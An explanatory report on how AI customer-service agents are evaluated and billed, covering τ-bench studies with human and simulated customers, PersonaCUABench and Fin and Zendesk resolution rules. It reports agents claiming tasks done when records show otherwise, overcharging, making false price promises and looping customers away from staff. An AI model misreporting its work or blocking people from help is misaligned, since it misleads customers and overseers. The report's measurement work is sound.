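When customers are asked whether they got what they wanted, their answers can differ sharply from the records. In a study from Carnegie Mellon University, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks. Three groups each covered every task, producing 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and the usual state check scored each conversation.

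Participants read the task instructions, chatted with the agent, and typed a stop command when they believed the task was finished. A survey then asked whether the agent had completed the task. It offered five answers:

- No, because of a policy issue that the agent clearly explained
- No, the task failed
- Partially
- Yes
- Fully, exceeding expectations

### Why the agent did worse with people

The agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks when people played the customer. Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks with 31 language models in that role. The agent's completion rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8 percent, so the choice of customer alone could raise its score by 14 points.

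The simulated customers were wordier, more polite and more accommodating than people. GPT-4o was fairly typical.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording, such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain wording, such as "I think" | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

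In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", got an error, tried again with a username, and later couldn't say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the same customer, it gave the same details in full sentences, the agent found the order immediately, and the conversation took three turns.

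Another task shows why an accommodating customer can be a problem. The agent had pulled up the wrong flight reservation, and the person refused its proposed changes and wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. When the agent told the simulated customer, GPT-4o, that a reservation wasn't for the trip the customer had described, GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway.

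In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in nearly 4,000 conversations about planning trips, meals, gifts and lessons. People usually worked through a problem step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts.

Telling a simulated customer to behave more like a person didn't work well. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. It became less polite, which was an improvement, but it expressed uncertainty in 13 percent of its messages, up from 7 percent, compared with 6 percent for people on the same tasks. More capable models weren't reliably better either. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.9 on the index, while the much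 older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3.

Training on real conversations looks more promising. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 88,000 technical-support chats from a telecommunications company for *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, published in November. Each model then wrote whole conversations, playing both the customer and the support worker. Sixteen volunteers chose the more realistic conversation from each pair they were shown, and the researchers used the 333 votes to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

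| Source of the conversation | Elo rating for realism |
|---|---|
| Real customers and support staff | 1111 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, after training | 1103 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, after training | 992 |
| Gemma 3 270M, after training | 947 |
| GPT-4o mini, with instructions only | 845 |

By the usual Elo formula, volunteers would prefer a real conversation to one by GPT-4o mini about 82 percent of the time, but to one by the trained Qwen model only about 51 percent of the time. An LLM judge, however, rated GPT-4o mini's customers as more coherent than real ones, 4.98 against 4.52 out of 5. The judge was also GPT-4o mini, so Veyret and colleagues suspect that it favoured its own writing.

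They measured realism, not task completion, so it isn't clear that their simulated customers would give more accurate completion rates. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people, and with each one, the agent's completion rate was lower than with people. They attribute this to the models' difficulty following a complicated brief.

People don't always follow the brief either, which may explain some of the gap. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries try 18 of the retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers then examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers.

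| Main source of the failure | With people | With simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

Some of these failures would probably happen with real customers, who are also vague and forgetful. But a customer who is owed $40 is less likely to forget the refund than a role-player who read about it in a task description. The 63.6 percent completion rate with role-players could therefore be too low for real customers, and 77.8 percent is probably too high.

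Simulated customers can also make the agent look worse. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded in 30.8 percent of attempts with Americans on tasks that it had failed in all five attempts with a simulated customer. Part of this is chance, because an agent with a 20 percent chance of success will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The completion rate also depended on which people took part, which a test with a single simulated customer can't reveal. It was 50.6 percent for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference persisted after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

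### Where people and the state check disagreed

Of Zhou and colleagues' 495 conversations, 315 passed the state check and 180 failed. People judged 127 of the failures (70.6 percent) successful and about 104 of the passes (33 percent) unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their judgments differed from the state check's results in about 231 conversations, or 47 percent of the total.

The overall completion rates show almost none of this. The agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks by the state check and about 68 percent by people's own judgement. Unlike here, the errors in the 1998 TOOT experiment all went in one direction, because every caller who had succeeded knew it.

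Some of the disagreement is only apparent. If policy forbids a refund and the agent explains this, the customer can truthfully answer "no" while the state check correctly gives the agent a pass. Of the conversations that people put in this category, 81 percent had passed. Zhou and colleagues also report how strongly people's answers were associated with the check (a Cramér's V of 0.168, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Working backwards from these figures, and assuming that "partially" counts as a failure, gives roughly this breakdown:

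| People's judgement | Passed the check | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 211 | 127 |
| Refused because of policy | 60 | 14 |
| Failed or only partly successful | 44 | 39 |
| Total | 315 | 180 |

On this reconstruction, more than half of the 104 passes that people didn't call successful were refusals. Zhou and colleagues criticise the check for rewarding conversations that leave the customer unhappy. That is fair if the aim is to measure satisfaction, but an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden refund has done its job. The other 44 passes are more worrying, and might include corrupt successes such as the upgrade for which an agent quoted $69 and charged $209.

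Leaving out the refusals doesn't make people's judgments agree much better with the check. People still judged 83 percent of the passes successful (211 out of 255) and 77 percent of the failures (127 out of 166). An evaluator who knew that a customer thought the task was done could infer very little about whether it had passed the check.

### A strict check or a trusting customer

The check may have been too strict in the 127 failures that participants judged successful, or the participants may have believed claims that the records contradicted.

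Zhou and colleagues favour the first. An agent can solve a problem in a reasonable way that the task's author didn't anticipate and still fail the check because it leaves different records. Many of the original τ-bench tasks also have known errors, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge could affect their figures.

The second explanation depends on what participants could see. They saw their instructions, the agent's messages, and some of its intermediate reasoning and tool use, such as searches. An attentive participant might have noticed that an agent never called the refund tool. But the survey didn't show them the final database or the correct answer, and some complained that the traces of reasoning and tool use made the agent's responses seem long-winded. Most of them probably judged by what the agent told them, as a real customer would.

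The published examples aren't enough to answer the question. Zhou and colleagues describe three conversations in detail: the air purifier, the wrong reservation and an exchange of luggage. All three illustrate how people and GPT-4o behave differently, but Zhou and colleagues don't say whether any of them passed the check or what records the agent left.

Advani's counts suggest that false claims explain only a minority of the 127. In those counts, false successes made up 13 percent of GPT-5.2's failures. At that rate, the 180 failures here would include about 23 false successes. The comparison is rough, partly because Advani's figure includes telecom tasks, where false success was rare. But even three times that rate would account for only about 70 of the 127.

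A third explanation is that participants didn't ask for everything in their instructions. Suppose somebody playing the lamp buyer forgets about the rug and asks only for the $40 refund. The agent issues it and tells her she's all set, and she agrees. The state check fails the conversation because the address hasn't changed, although the agent did everything she asked and told her the truth. This explanation is quite plausible because Seshadri and colleagues found that the customer caused most of the failures when people played that role.

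The published counts of false success rely on the state check to identify failures, so each explanation affects them differently. If the check is wrong, some of the claims counted as false were true, and the counts are too high. If customers believed false claims, the counts are right and the problem is worse than it looks, because neither thanks nor a good rating would reveal it. If participants left out part of the task, the agent had done what the customer asked, and counting its claim as a false success blames the agent for the customer's omission. Simulated customers also leave out parts of tasks, so this could affect counts from ordinary τ-bench runs too.

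One could measure how much each explanation contributes by comparing what the agent claimed in each of the 127 conversations with what its tools did.

### Showing users the records

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Thinkingbox, tested more directly how far users' judgements depend on what they can see. In their October benchmark, *PersonaCUABench*, agents use a web browser to do 74 tasks. About half require an action, such as booking a stay or sending an email, and the rest only require finding information.

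A language model plays a user with a particular background, such as a retired person on a low income, and requests the task in that user's words. The agent sees only this request and the answers to any questions it asks. When the agent finishes, the simulated user reads its report, looks at the pages it left open, and judges whether it did what was asked. For tasks that change a website, the simulated user judges again after seeing what changed.

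Across nine models, 800 of these action runs failed. Users thought the task was done in 56 percent of the failed runs when they first read the report, but in only 27 percent once they had seen the changes to the site.

Li and colleagues looked more closely at 343 failures in which the same model had succeeded when given the original wording of the task.

| Type of failure | Runs | Judged done from the report | Judged done after seeing the site |
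|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped where the user had asked it to | 138 | 62% | 7% |
| Other failure, misleading report | 75 | 55% | 33% |
| Other failure, accurate report | 130 | 41% | 24% |

In the first group, users had asked for a draft, or wanted to review or finish the action themselves. The agent obeyed, and the state check failed it for not sending or booking anything. The agent was right to stop, although these runs look like premature termination in the records. The users' later change of mind is an artefact of the test. The simulated user still has its original instruction to complete the action, and marks the agent down when it finds that this wasn't done.

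The other two groups provide some evidence for both explanations of Zhou and colleagues' result. Users were more likely to believe a failed task was done if the report was misleading, and many changed their minds after seeing the site. But 41 percent judged the task done even when the report was accurate, so false claims can't be the whole explanation. Some also stood by their judgement after seeing the changes, which could mean the check was too strict or the simulated user was too easily pleased.

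The simulated users' judgements are only a rough substitute for people's. Two human annotators rated satisfaction for 22 of the tasks on the same five-point scale. Each matched the simulated user's rating exactly in about 37 percent of cases and came within one point of it in nearly 80 percent.

The rate of misleading reports varied greatly between models. Among the action-task failures that Li and colleagues examined, the agent's final message didn't match the outcome in 6 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 14 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 39 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

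### Completed tasks and satisfied users

Participants in the Carnegie Mellon study also rated how efficient the agent was, how human it seemed, how smooth the conversation was, and whether they would use the agent again. These ratings were almost the same whether or not the conversation passed the state check. An evaluator interested in both completion and satisfaction therefore has to measure them separately.

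Replacing the human raters with an LLM introduces other errors. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer the same survey and compared its answers with people's.

| Survey question | GPT-5.1's average compared with people's | Difference as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent seem human? | 1.11 higher | 55% |
| Would you use it again? | 0.83 higher | 21% |
| Did it complete the task? | 0.15 lower | 4% |

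GPT-5.1 rated the experience much too high and rated completion slightly lower than people did. Zhou and colleagues count the lower completion ratings as an error, but those ratings could be more accurate if people had believed some false claims. The average completion rating is also hard to interpret because a properly explained refusal has no obvious place on a scale from failure to success. The high experience ratings are a clearer problem, because a company that used GPT-5.1 to estimate how many customers would come back would probably overestimate the number.

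PersonaCUABench also shows that a completed task can leave the user dissatisfied. Simulated users gave the top rating to only 62.7 percent of the 646 runs that met every requirement, and rated 25.9 percent of them 3 or lower. When a user with no particular background gave the agent the original instruction word for word, 84.1 percent of completed runs got the top rating.

One reason is that the completion score measures the original task, while the user may have asked for something slightly different. The share of requirements met fell from 68.9 percent with the original wording to 44.1 percent with the users' own. In most of the runs that lost points, the agent tried to meet a requirement the user mentioned but got it wrong. But in 28 percent of them, the user had either asked the agent to stop early or never mentioned the requirements it missed. In one health task, the original instruction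 named three businesses, but the user asked for a nearby gym instead. The agent found one and the user was satisfied, but the run failed every requirement.

Individual satisfaction ratings can also be unreliable. In a task about hiring a freelancer, an older simulated user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. Agents based on MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stopped before sending it, and both failed the state check. The user gave the MiniMax agent 5 out of 5, but gave the DeepSeek agent 2 because in that conversation it still wanted the freelancer hired.

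## Fin and Zendesk, where silence can count as a resolution

A company answering its own customers usually has no answer key like τ-bench's, so its software has to infer from the conversation whether the task is finished. That inference depends largely on what the customer does after the agent's last message, and many customers do nothing. Some vendors also charge for each conversation their agent resolves, so how they count silent customers affects the bill as well as the completion rate.

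### Confirmed and assumed resolutions

Fin is a customer-service agent from Intercom, a software company that has since renamed itself after the product. A company profile published by Enterprise Ireland, a state agency, puts Fin's volume at more than 2 million resolved conversations a week. Fin's pricing page recognises two kinds of resolution:

- In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks".
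- In an assumed resolution, the customer lets 24 hours pass after Fin's last answer without asking for more help.

Either one costs the company using Fin $0.99, with at most one charge per conversation. The table applies the rules to the lamp buyer.

| What happens | Label | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| She replies "Ok thanks" | Confirmed resolution | $0.99 |
| She says nothing for 24 hours | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
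| The answer annoys her and she leaves without a word | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Fin asks which item arrived damaged and she never replies | Abandoned | None |
| She asks for a person | Escalated | None |
| Fin follows the shop's instructions to collect her details and pass refunds to staff | Procedure handoff | $0.99 |
| She returns to the same conversation for more help | Resolution cancelled | Reversed |

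The rule about clarifying questions is sensible, because at that point Fin hasn't answered anything. But it means that Intercom earns more from a guess than from a question if the customer is about to leave. Intercom earns $0.99 if Fin guesses that the damaged item was the rug and explains how to return one before she leaves, but nothing if Fin only asks which item was damaged. The published rules give no sign that Intercom trains Fin to guess.

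Fin hands a conversation to a person, free of charge, when it detects that the customer is frustrated, but it can't detect frustration in a customer who closes the window without complaining.

The chat can also close long before the 24 hours are up. According to O'Donovan's guide to Intercom's reports, *Reporting metrics & attributes*, an assumed resolution closes automatically after three minutes. A customer who left to look for her order number might find the chat closed, though she can still return to it.

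In *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, another of Intercom's help articles, Sher explains that a company can have Fin collect information before it passes a customer to a member of staff. If a customer asks for a person but gives up when Fin requests her details, the conversation still counts as resolved and Intercom still charges for it. Sher also writes that Intercom doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person at any point, which contradicts this rule. The exception is hard to defend, because this customer has said that she needs more help.

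### Verified and contained resolutions at Zendesk

Zendesk bills for "automated resolutions", requests that its AI agent resolves without a human. It also counts silence as a resolution, but for most conversations a language model then reads the text and decides whether the agent dealt with the request.

Until May 2026, the waiting period depended on the channel and the product, as Zendesk set out in its earlier rules.

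| Channel | When Zendesk decided | Check by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat agent | After 72 hours of inactivity | Yes |
| Advanced chat agent | 2 hours after the first message by default, and at most 72 | Yes |
| Advanced email agent | 72 hours after the first message | Yes |
| Automatic reply with a help article | After 72 hours with no reply, if the customer had clicked on the article | None listed |
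| Automatic reply based on topic, language or mood | After 72 hours with no reply | None listed |

Two hours is a very short wait when a refund takes three working days to arrive. The requirement in the last row was even weaker, since the customer only had to receive an automatic message and not reply.

Zendesk's current rules, in force since 18 May 2026, set a single window of 72 hours without a follow-up from the customer, after which a language model reads the conversation. If the model judges that the agent satisfactorily resolved the request, the conversation counts as a "verified resolution" and the business using the agent pays for it. Otherwise it counts as a "contained resolution", which is free. Conversations that end with a human employee are "assisted escalations" and are also free.

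Zendesk's rule is stricter than Fin's when the customer goes silent. If the lamp buyer asks for a refund, gets an article about rugs and doesn't reply, the model can detect the mismatch, and Zendesk then charges nothing, while Intercom would charge $0.99. But the model works from the text of the conversation, so it can miss a false success, as other LLM judges do.

Zendesk changed its published rate at the same time, in the opposite direction. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the automated resolution rate used to be the share of conversations with a verified resolution. Now it adds the contained ones:

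automated resolution rate = (contained + verified) ÷ all conversations

A conversation that fails the language model's check therefore no longer lowers the rate. Zendesk warns companies that their rate may rise as a result, and says the new figure better reflects how much work the agents handle. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but "resolution" is the wrong name for it. In its own guide to the metric, *Automated resolution rate*, Zendesk advises leaving out abandoned chats, repeat contacts and "contained" interactions in which the user gives up.

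### A thousand conversations

Suppose the shop's agent has 1,000 conversations in a month. In 300 of them the customer confirms that the answer helped, in 350 the customer goes silent after an answer, and the agent escalates the other 350 to staff. Under Fin's rule the resolution rate is 65 percent, and the shop pays for 650 resolutions, or $643.50.

If the 300 confirmations are right and every escalation counts as a failure, the true rate depends only on the silent customers:

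true rate = (300 + 350 × s) ÷ 1,000

Here s is the share of silent customers who got what they wanted. If none of them did, the true rate is 30 percent, and if all of them did, it is 65 percent, which is the reported rate. The data can't narrow this range.

The lower limit may also be too high, because some customers confirm a refund that doesn't exist. If 30 of the 300 confirmations were mistaken, the limit would fall to 27 percent.

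Zendesk's method gives different figures for the same month. Suppose its language model classifies all 300 confirmed conversations and 200 of the silent ones as resolved. The shop then pays for 500 resolutions. Its automated resolution rate is 65 percent under the new formula and would have been 50 percent under the old one.

The shop could narrow the range by following up with a random sample of the silent customers. If it reaches 100 of them and 70 got what they wanted, s is about 0.70 and the true rate is about 54.5 percent. The margin of error on the 70 percent is about 9 points, which puts the true rate between roughly 51 and 58 percent. At 54.5 percent, each real resolution costs the shop $1.18 instead of $0.99.

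Many people who ignored the agent will also ignore the follow-up. If only 40 of the 100 answer, and 28 of those got what they wanted, all or none of the other 60 might have too. Then s could be anywhere from 28 to 88 percent, and the true rate from about 40 to 61 percent, even before allowing for sampling error. The shop would do better to check its own records where it can.

Changing the denominator can also change the rate. In July 2026, Intercom stopped counting conversations in which Fin was active but had no opportunity to answer, for example because the company had told it to pass a topic to staff. In *Update to Fin performance metrics*, Sher gives the example of a company with 1,000 conversations. Fin was active in 750, had a chance to answer in 500 and resolved 250. Fin's resolution rate rose from 33 percent (250 out of 750) to 50 percent (250 out of 500), although it had resolved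 the same conversations. The automation rate, which divides by all 1,000 conversations, stayed at 25 percent. The new denominator is arguably a fairer measure of Fin, but anyone comparing June with August needs to know about the change.

### The case for counting silence

Zendesk defended counting silence as a resolution in *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, a discussion of an earlier version of its rules. It argued that people won't click a button to confirm every time they get the information they need, and added that more than 90 percent of tickets are resolved within 72 hours. That figure supports waiting 72 hours, but it doesn't show how many silent customers were satisfied.

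Other data confirm that most customers don't give feedback even when asked. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that customers on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao rated only 17 percent of chats.

Intercom also reverses the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, even in a later billing period. This corrects some cases where it wrongly assumed a resolution, without anyone having to dispute the charge.

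A vendor that charges by outcome has a reason to make its agent work, while one that charges for every conversation earns the same whether or not the agent helps. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge*, an analyst's review, approves of paying for verified resolutions because it ties the vendor's income to the results its customers want. Under Fin's rule, the shop pays nothing when the agent admits it has no answer. But it pays $0.99 for a false success unless the customer finds out and comes back to the same chat.

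### Objections from the companies that pay

In the May 2025 post *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Fin customer bosbeest (2025) reviewed four weeks of tickets. Fin had taken part in 40 and marked 16 as resolved, a rate of 40 percent. By bosbeest's reading, Fin hadn't solved 9 of those 16. The post gives the corrected rate as 12.5 percent, but the remaining 7 out of 40 is 17.5 percent, still less than half the rate Fin reported.

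The main complaint was that a ticket stayed "resolved by Fin" even when staff had to answer the customer afterwards. Intercom had announced at an event that month that a staff reply would cancel the charge. It retracted this in the same discussion as the complaint and apologised. If a customer has received an answer and hasn't asked for more help, the charge stands, whatever staff do next.

This rule prevents a company from avoiding the charge by adding a staff reply to every conversation Fin handled. But it also discourages careful work, because the company still pays for a wrong answer that an employee notices and corrects before the customer complains. The charge could instead depend on whether an employee had to do something Fin claimed to have done, such as issuing a refund. That would be harder to fake, though somebody would have to check it.

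Another objection concerns customers who come back by a different route. In August 2026, a user called evidueMaker (2026), in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, pointed out that Intercom's refund covers only a return to the same conversation. If the lamp buyer's money doesn't arrive and she sends an email or starts a new chat, the first charge stands. If Fin answers the new chat and she goes silent again, the shop pays twice for one unsolved problem. (EvidueMaker disclosed an interest, having considered building a product to audit such cases.)

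The replies suggest the problem is smaller for some companies than for others. One user had audited Fin's resolutions several times at a company with about 2,000 conversations a month, and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. In most of those, the user thought Fin had given a good answer that the customer hadn't followed or hadn't liked. This is very different from bosbeest's 9 out of 16. Both users decided for themselves what counted as resolved, and neither company is a representative sample.

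Another contributor described how to measure returns across channels:

1. Export the conversations that Fin marked as resolved, with the customer's identity and the time.
2. Export contacts from email, telephone and any other system, with the same details.
3. Match them by customer and flag any contact within 72 hours of a resolution, then repeat with seven days.
4. Read a sample of the flagged contacts to separate unsolved problems from new ones.

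Two contributors recommended also checking the billing records whenever Fin had promised a refund or a plan change. This is a state check done after the conversation.

The last objection, which Intercom raises about its competitors, is that the vendor judges its own work. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a guide for buyers, warns of a conflict of interest when a vendor's AI both handles a conversation and decides whether it was resolved, especially if the vendor charges for the result. Zendesk's verification fits that description. But Intercom also sets the rule that lets it charge $0.99 when a customer stops replying, and the quality score it offers as a further check also comes from its own AI.

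Zendesk lets a buyer inspect the category assigned to each conversation and the reason for it, according to its guide to the new pricing. This makes an outside audit possible, but the buyer has to do it.

### The recontact rate

Fin's guide also advises buyers to ask how many "resolved" conversations customers reopen within 24 hours. In May 2026, an Intercom customer requested a similar measure. *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (Osmundsen, 2026) pointed out that even a customer who confirms a resolution may later discover that it didn't work, and proposed counting people who start a new conversation soon afterwards. Intercom marked the request as released on 23 June.

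Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* defines the recontact rate as the percentage of conversations that a customer started within 24 hours of a previous resolution. There are also versions for 48 and 72 hours.

The recontact rate is easy to misread because its denominator is all new conversations in the period. Suppose 65 of the shop's 1,000 conversations came from customers who had received one of the 650 resolutions in the previous 24 hours. The recontact rate is 6.5 percent (65 out of 1,000), but 10 percent of the resolutions led to a return (65 out of 650). The gap widens as the agent resolves fewer conversations. With 100 resolutions and 50 returns in 1,000 conversations, the recontact rate would be 5 percent, although half of the resolutions had led to a return.

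The rate also includes customers who come back about something else, and it can't include emails to addresses that Intercom doesn't manage. The rate doesn't affect the bill, because Intercom reverses a charge only when the customer returns to the original conversation.

### Repeat contact in two field experiments

Researchers working with companies have published better evidence on how often people come back. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues reported a randomized test at their company, T-Tech, in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (November 2026). Customers with questions about a referral programme that pays a bonus for inviting friends got either the existing bot, which followed fixed scenarios, or a new agent based on a language model. Each system handled more than 17,000 conversations over eight days.

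| | Existing bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Customers who answered the satisfaction survey | 10.1% | 8.8% |

The new agent closed many more conversations on its own, and fewer customers came back, which is good evidence that it wasn't raising its closure rate just by driving people away. Human reviewers found at least one error in 9.3 percent of its conversations, compared with 25.9 percent of the old bot's.

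But while the new agent closed 80.8 percent of conversations without an operator, 28.9 percent of all its conversations led to another contact within 48 hours. Stoianov and colleagues warn that closing a conversation doesn't necessarily mean resolving it. If both rates cover the same conversations, the agent closed between 51.9 and 71.1 percent with no operator and no repeat contact within 48 hours. The lower limit assumes that every repeat contact followed a conversation the agent had closed, and the upper limit is the share of all conversations with no repeat contact. Over five days, the range falls to between 41 and 60 percent.

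Some of those customers will have come back about another matter, and some would have come back even if they had talked to a person. The experiment at Alibaba helps here because it compared an AI agent with people. In August 2024, Wang and colleagues followed 647 customer-service workers on Taobao through about 680,000 chats. Some of the workers supervised an AI agent that handled their simpler chats, while the others handled all their chats themselves.

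People handled most of these chats, and 43 percent of all the chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. A 30 percent return rate might therefore look terrible for an AI agent but be normal for the kind of problem it handles. For the simpler chats, bringing in the AI agent made no statistically significant difference to repeat contact, but it lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

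The AI agent finished 35 percent of its chats without help. Customers came back after these about as often as after similar chats handled by people, but rated them 0.86 points lower. The agent probably looks better in this comparison than it should, because its supervisors and the monitoring software had removed many of the chats going badly. Wang and colleagues suspect that the ratings were lower because customers disliked how the agent communicated.

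Results were worst when the software called in a person only after detecting frustration. Compared with similar chats that people handled from the start, repeat contact was 6 percentage points higher and ratings were 0.93 points lower. Workers also put less effort into these chats than into those they took over after technical failures. When workers stepped in earlier on their own initiative, repeat contact was slightly lower than in the comparison group, though the evidence is weak. Intercom doesn't charge for handing over an angry customer, which is fair to the company paying for the service, but the handover may come too late to help the customer.

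The agent at Alibaba is more than two years old, and the one at T-Tech could look things up but not change any records. Neither experiment shows how often customers return after a current agent claims to have issued a refund.

### Customers who can't reach a person

A customer may also stop replying because the company offers no help other than the agent. The China Consumers Association handled 985,928 complaints in the first half of 2026, slightly fewer than a year earlier, but complaints about AI customer service and other AI tools increased notably, according to China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026). The main grievances were broken promises by companies, difficulty in reaching a person, and wrong answers. More companies were presumably using such agents, so the increase doesn't show that the agents had got worse.

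*AI客服承诺不实怎么办* ("What to do when AI customer service makes false promises"), a People's Daily article by Qi (2026), describes how some platforms' agents keep customers away from staff by repeating the same answers in a loop or sending people through several layers of menus. In one case from China Daily, a man who had bought the wrong version of a game received only automated replies directing him to other services, and couldn't find anyone to process his refund. If a customer like him gave up without explicitly asking for a person, the conversation would count as an assumed resolution under Fin's rule. Zendesk's model might detect that he hadn't been helped, in which case the company wouldn't pay, but the conversation would still raise its automated resolution rate.

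Other complaints concerned promises made by AI agents. A used-car platform's agent told a buyer that the price of 28,700 yuan included the transfer and registration fees, and he paid a 2,000 yuan deposit. A salesperson then asked for another 1,000 yuan for the transfer. Qi reports that some businesses refuse to honour such promises because, they say, an AI's answer doesn't represent the company. The association rejects this argument because a business that uses an AI agent is providing the agent's answers as part of its service. It also wants these businesses to give customers a clear and convenient way to reach a person.

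A recontact rate wouldn't necessarily reveal these failures. In June, a woman's smart lock failed and shut her family, including a six-month-old baby, out of their home. She called the manufacturer's hotline, reached only an AI agent, waited about 50 minutes and then paid for a locksmith herself. Once the door was open, she no longer needed to call back about getting in.
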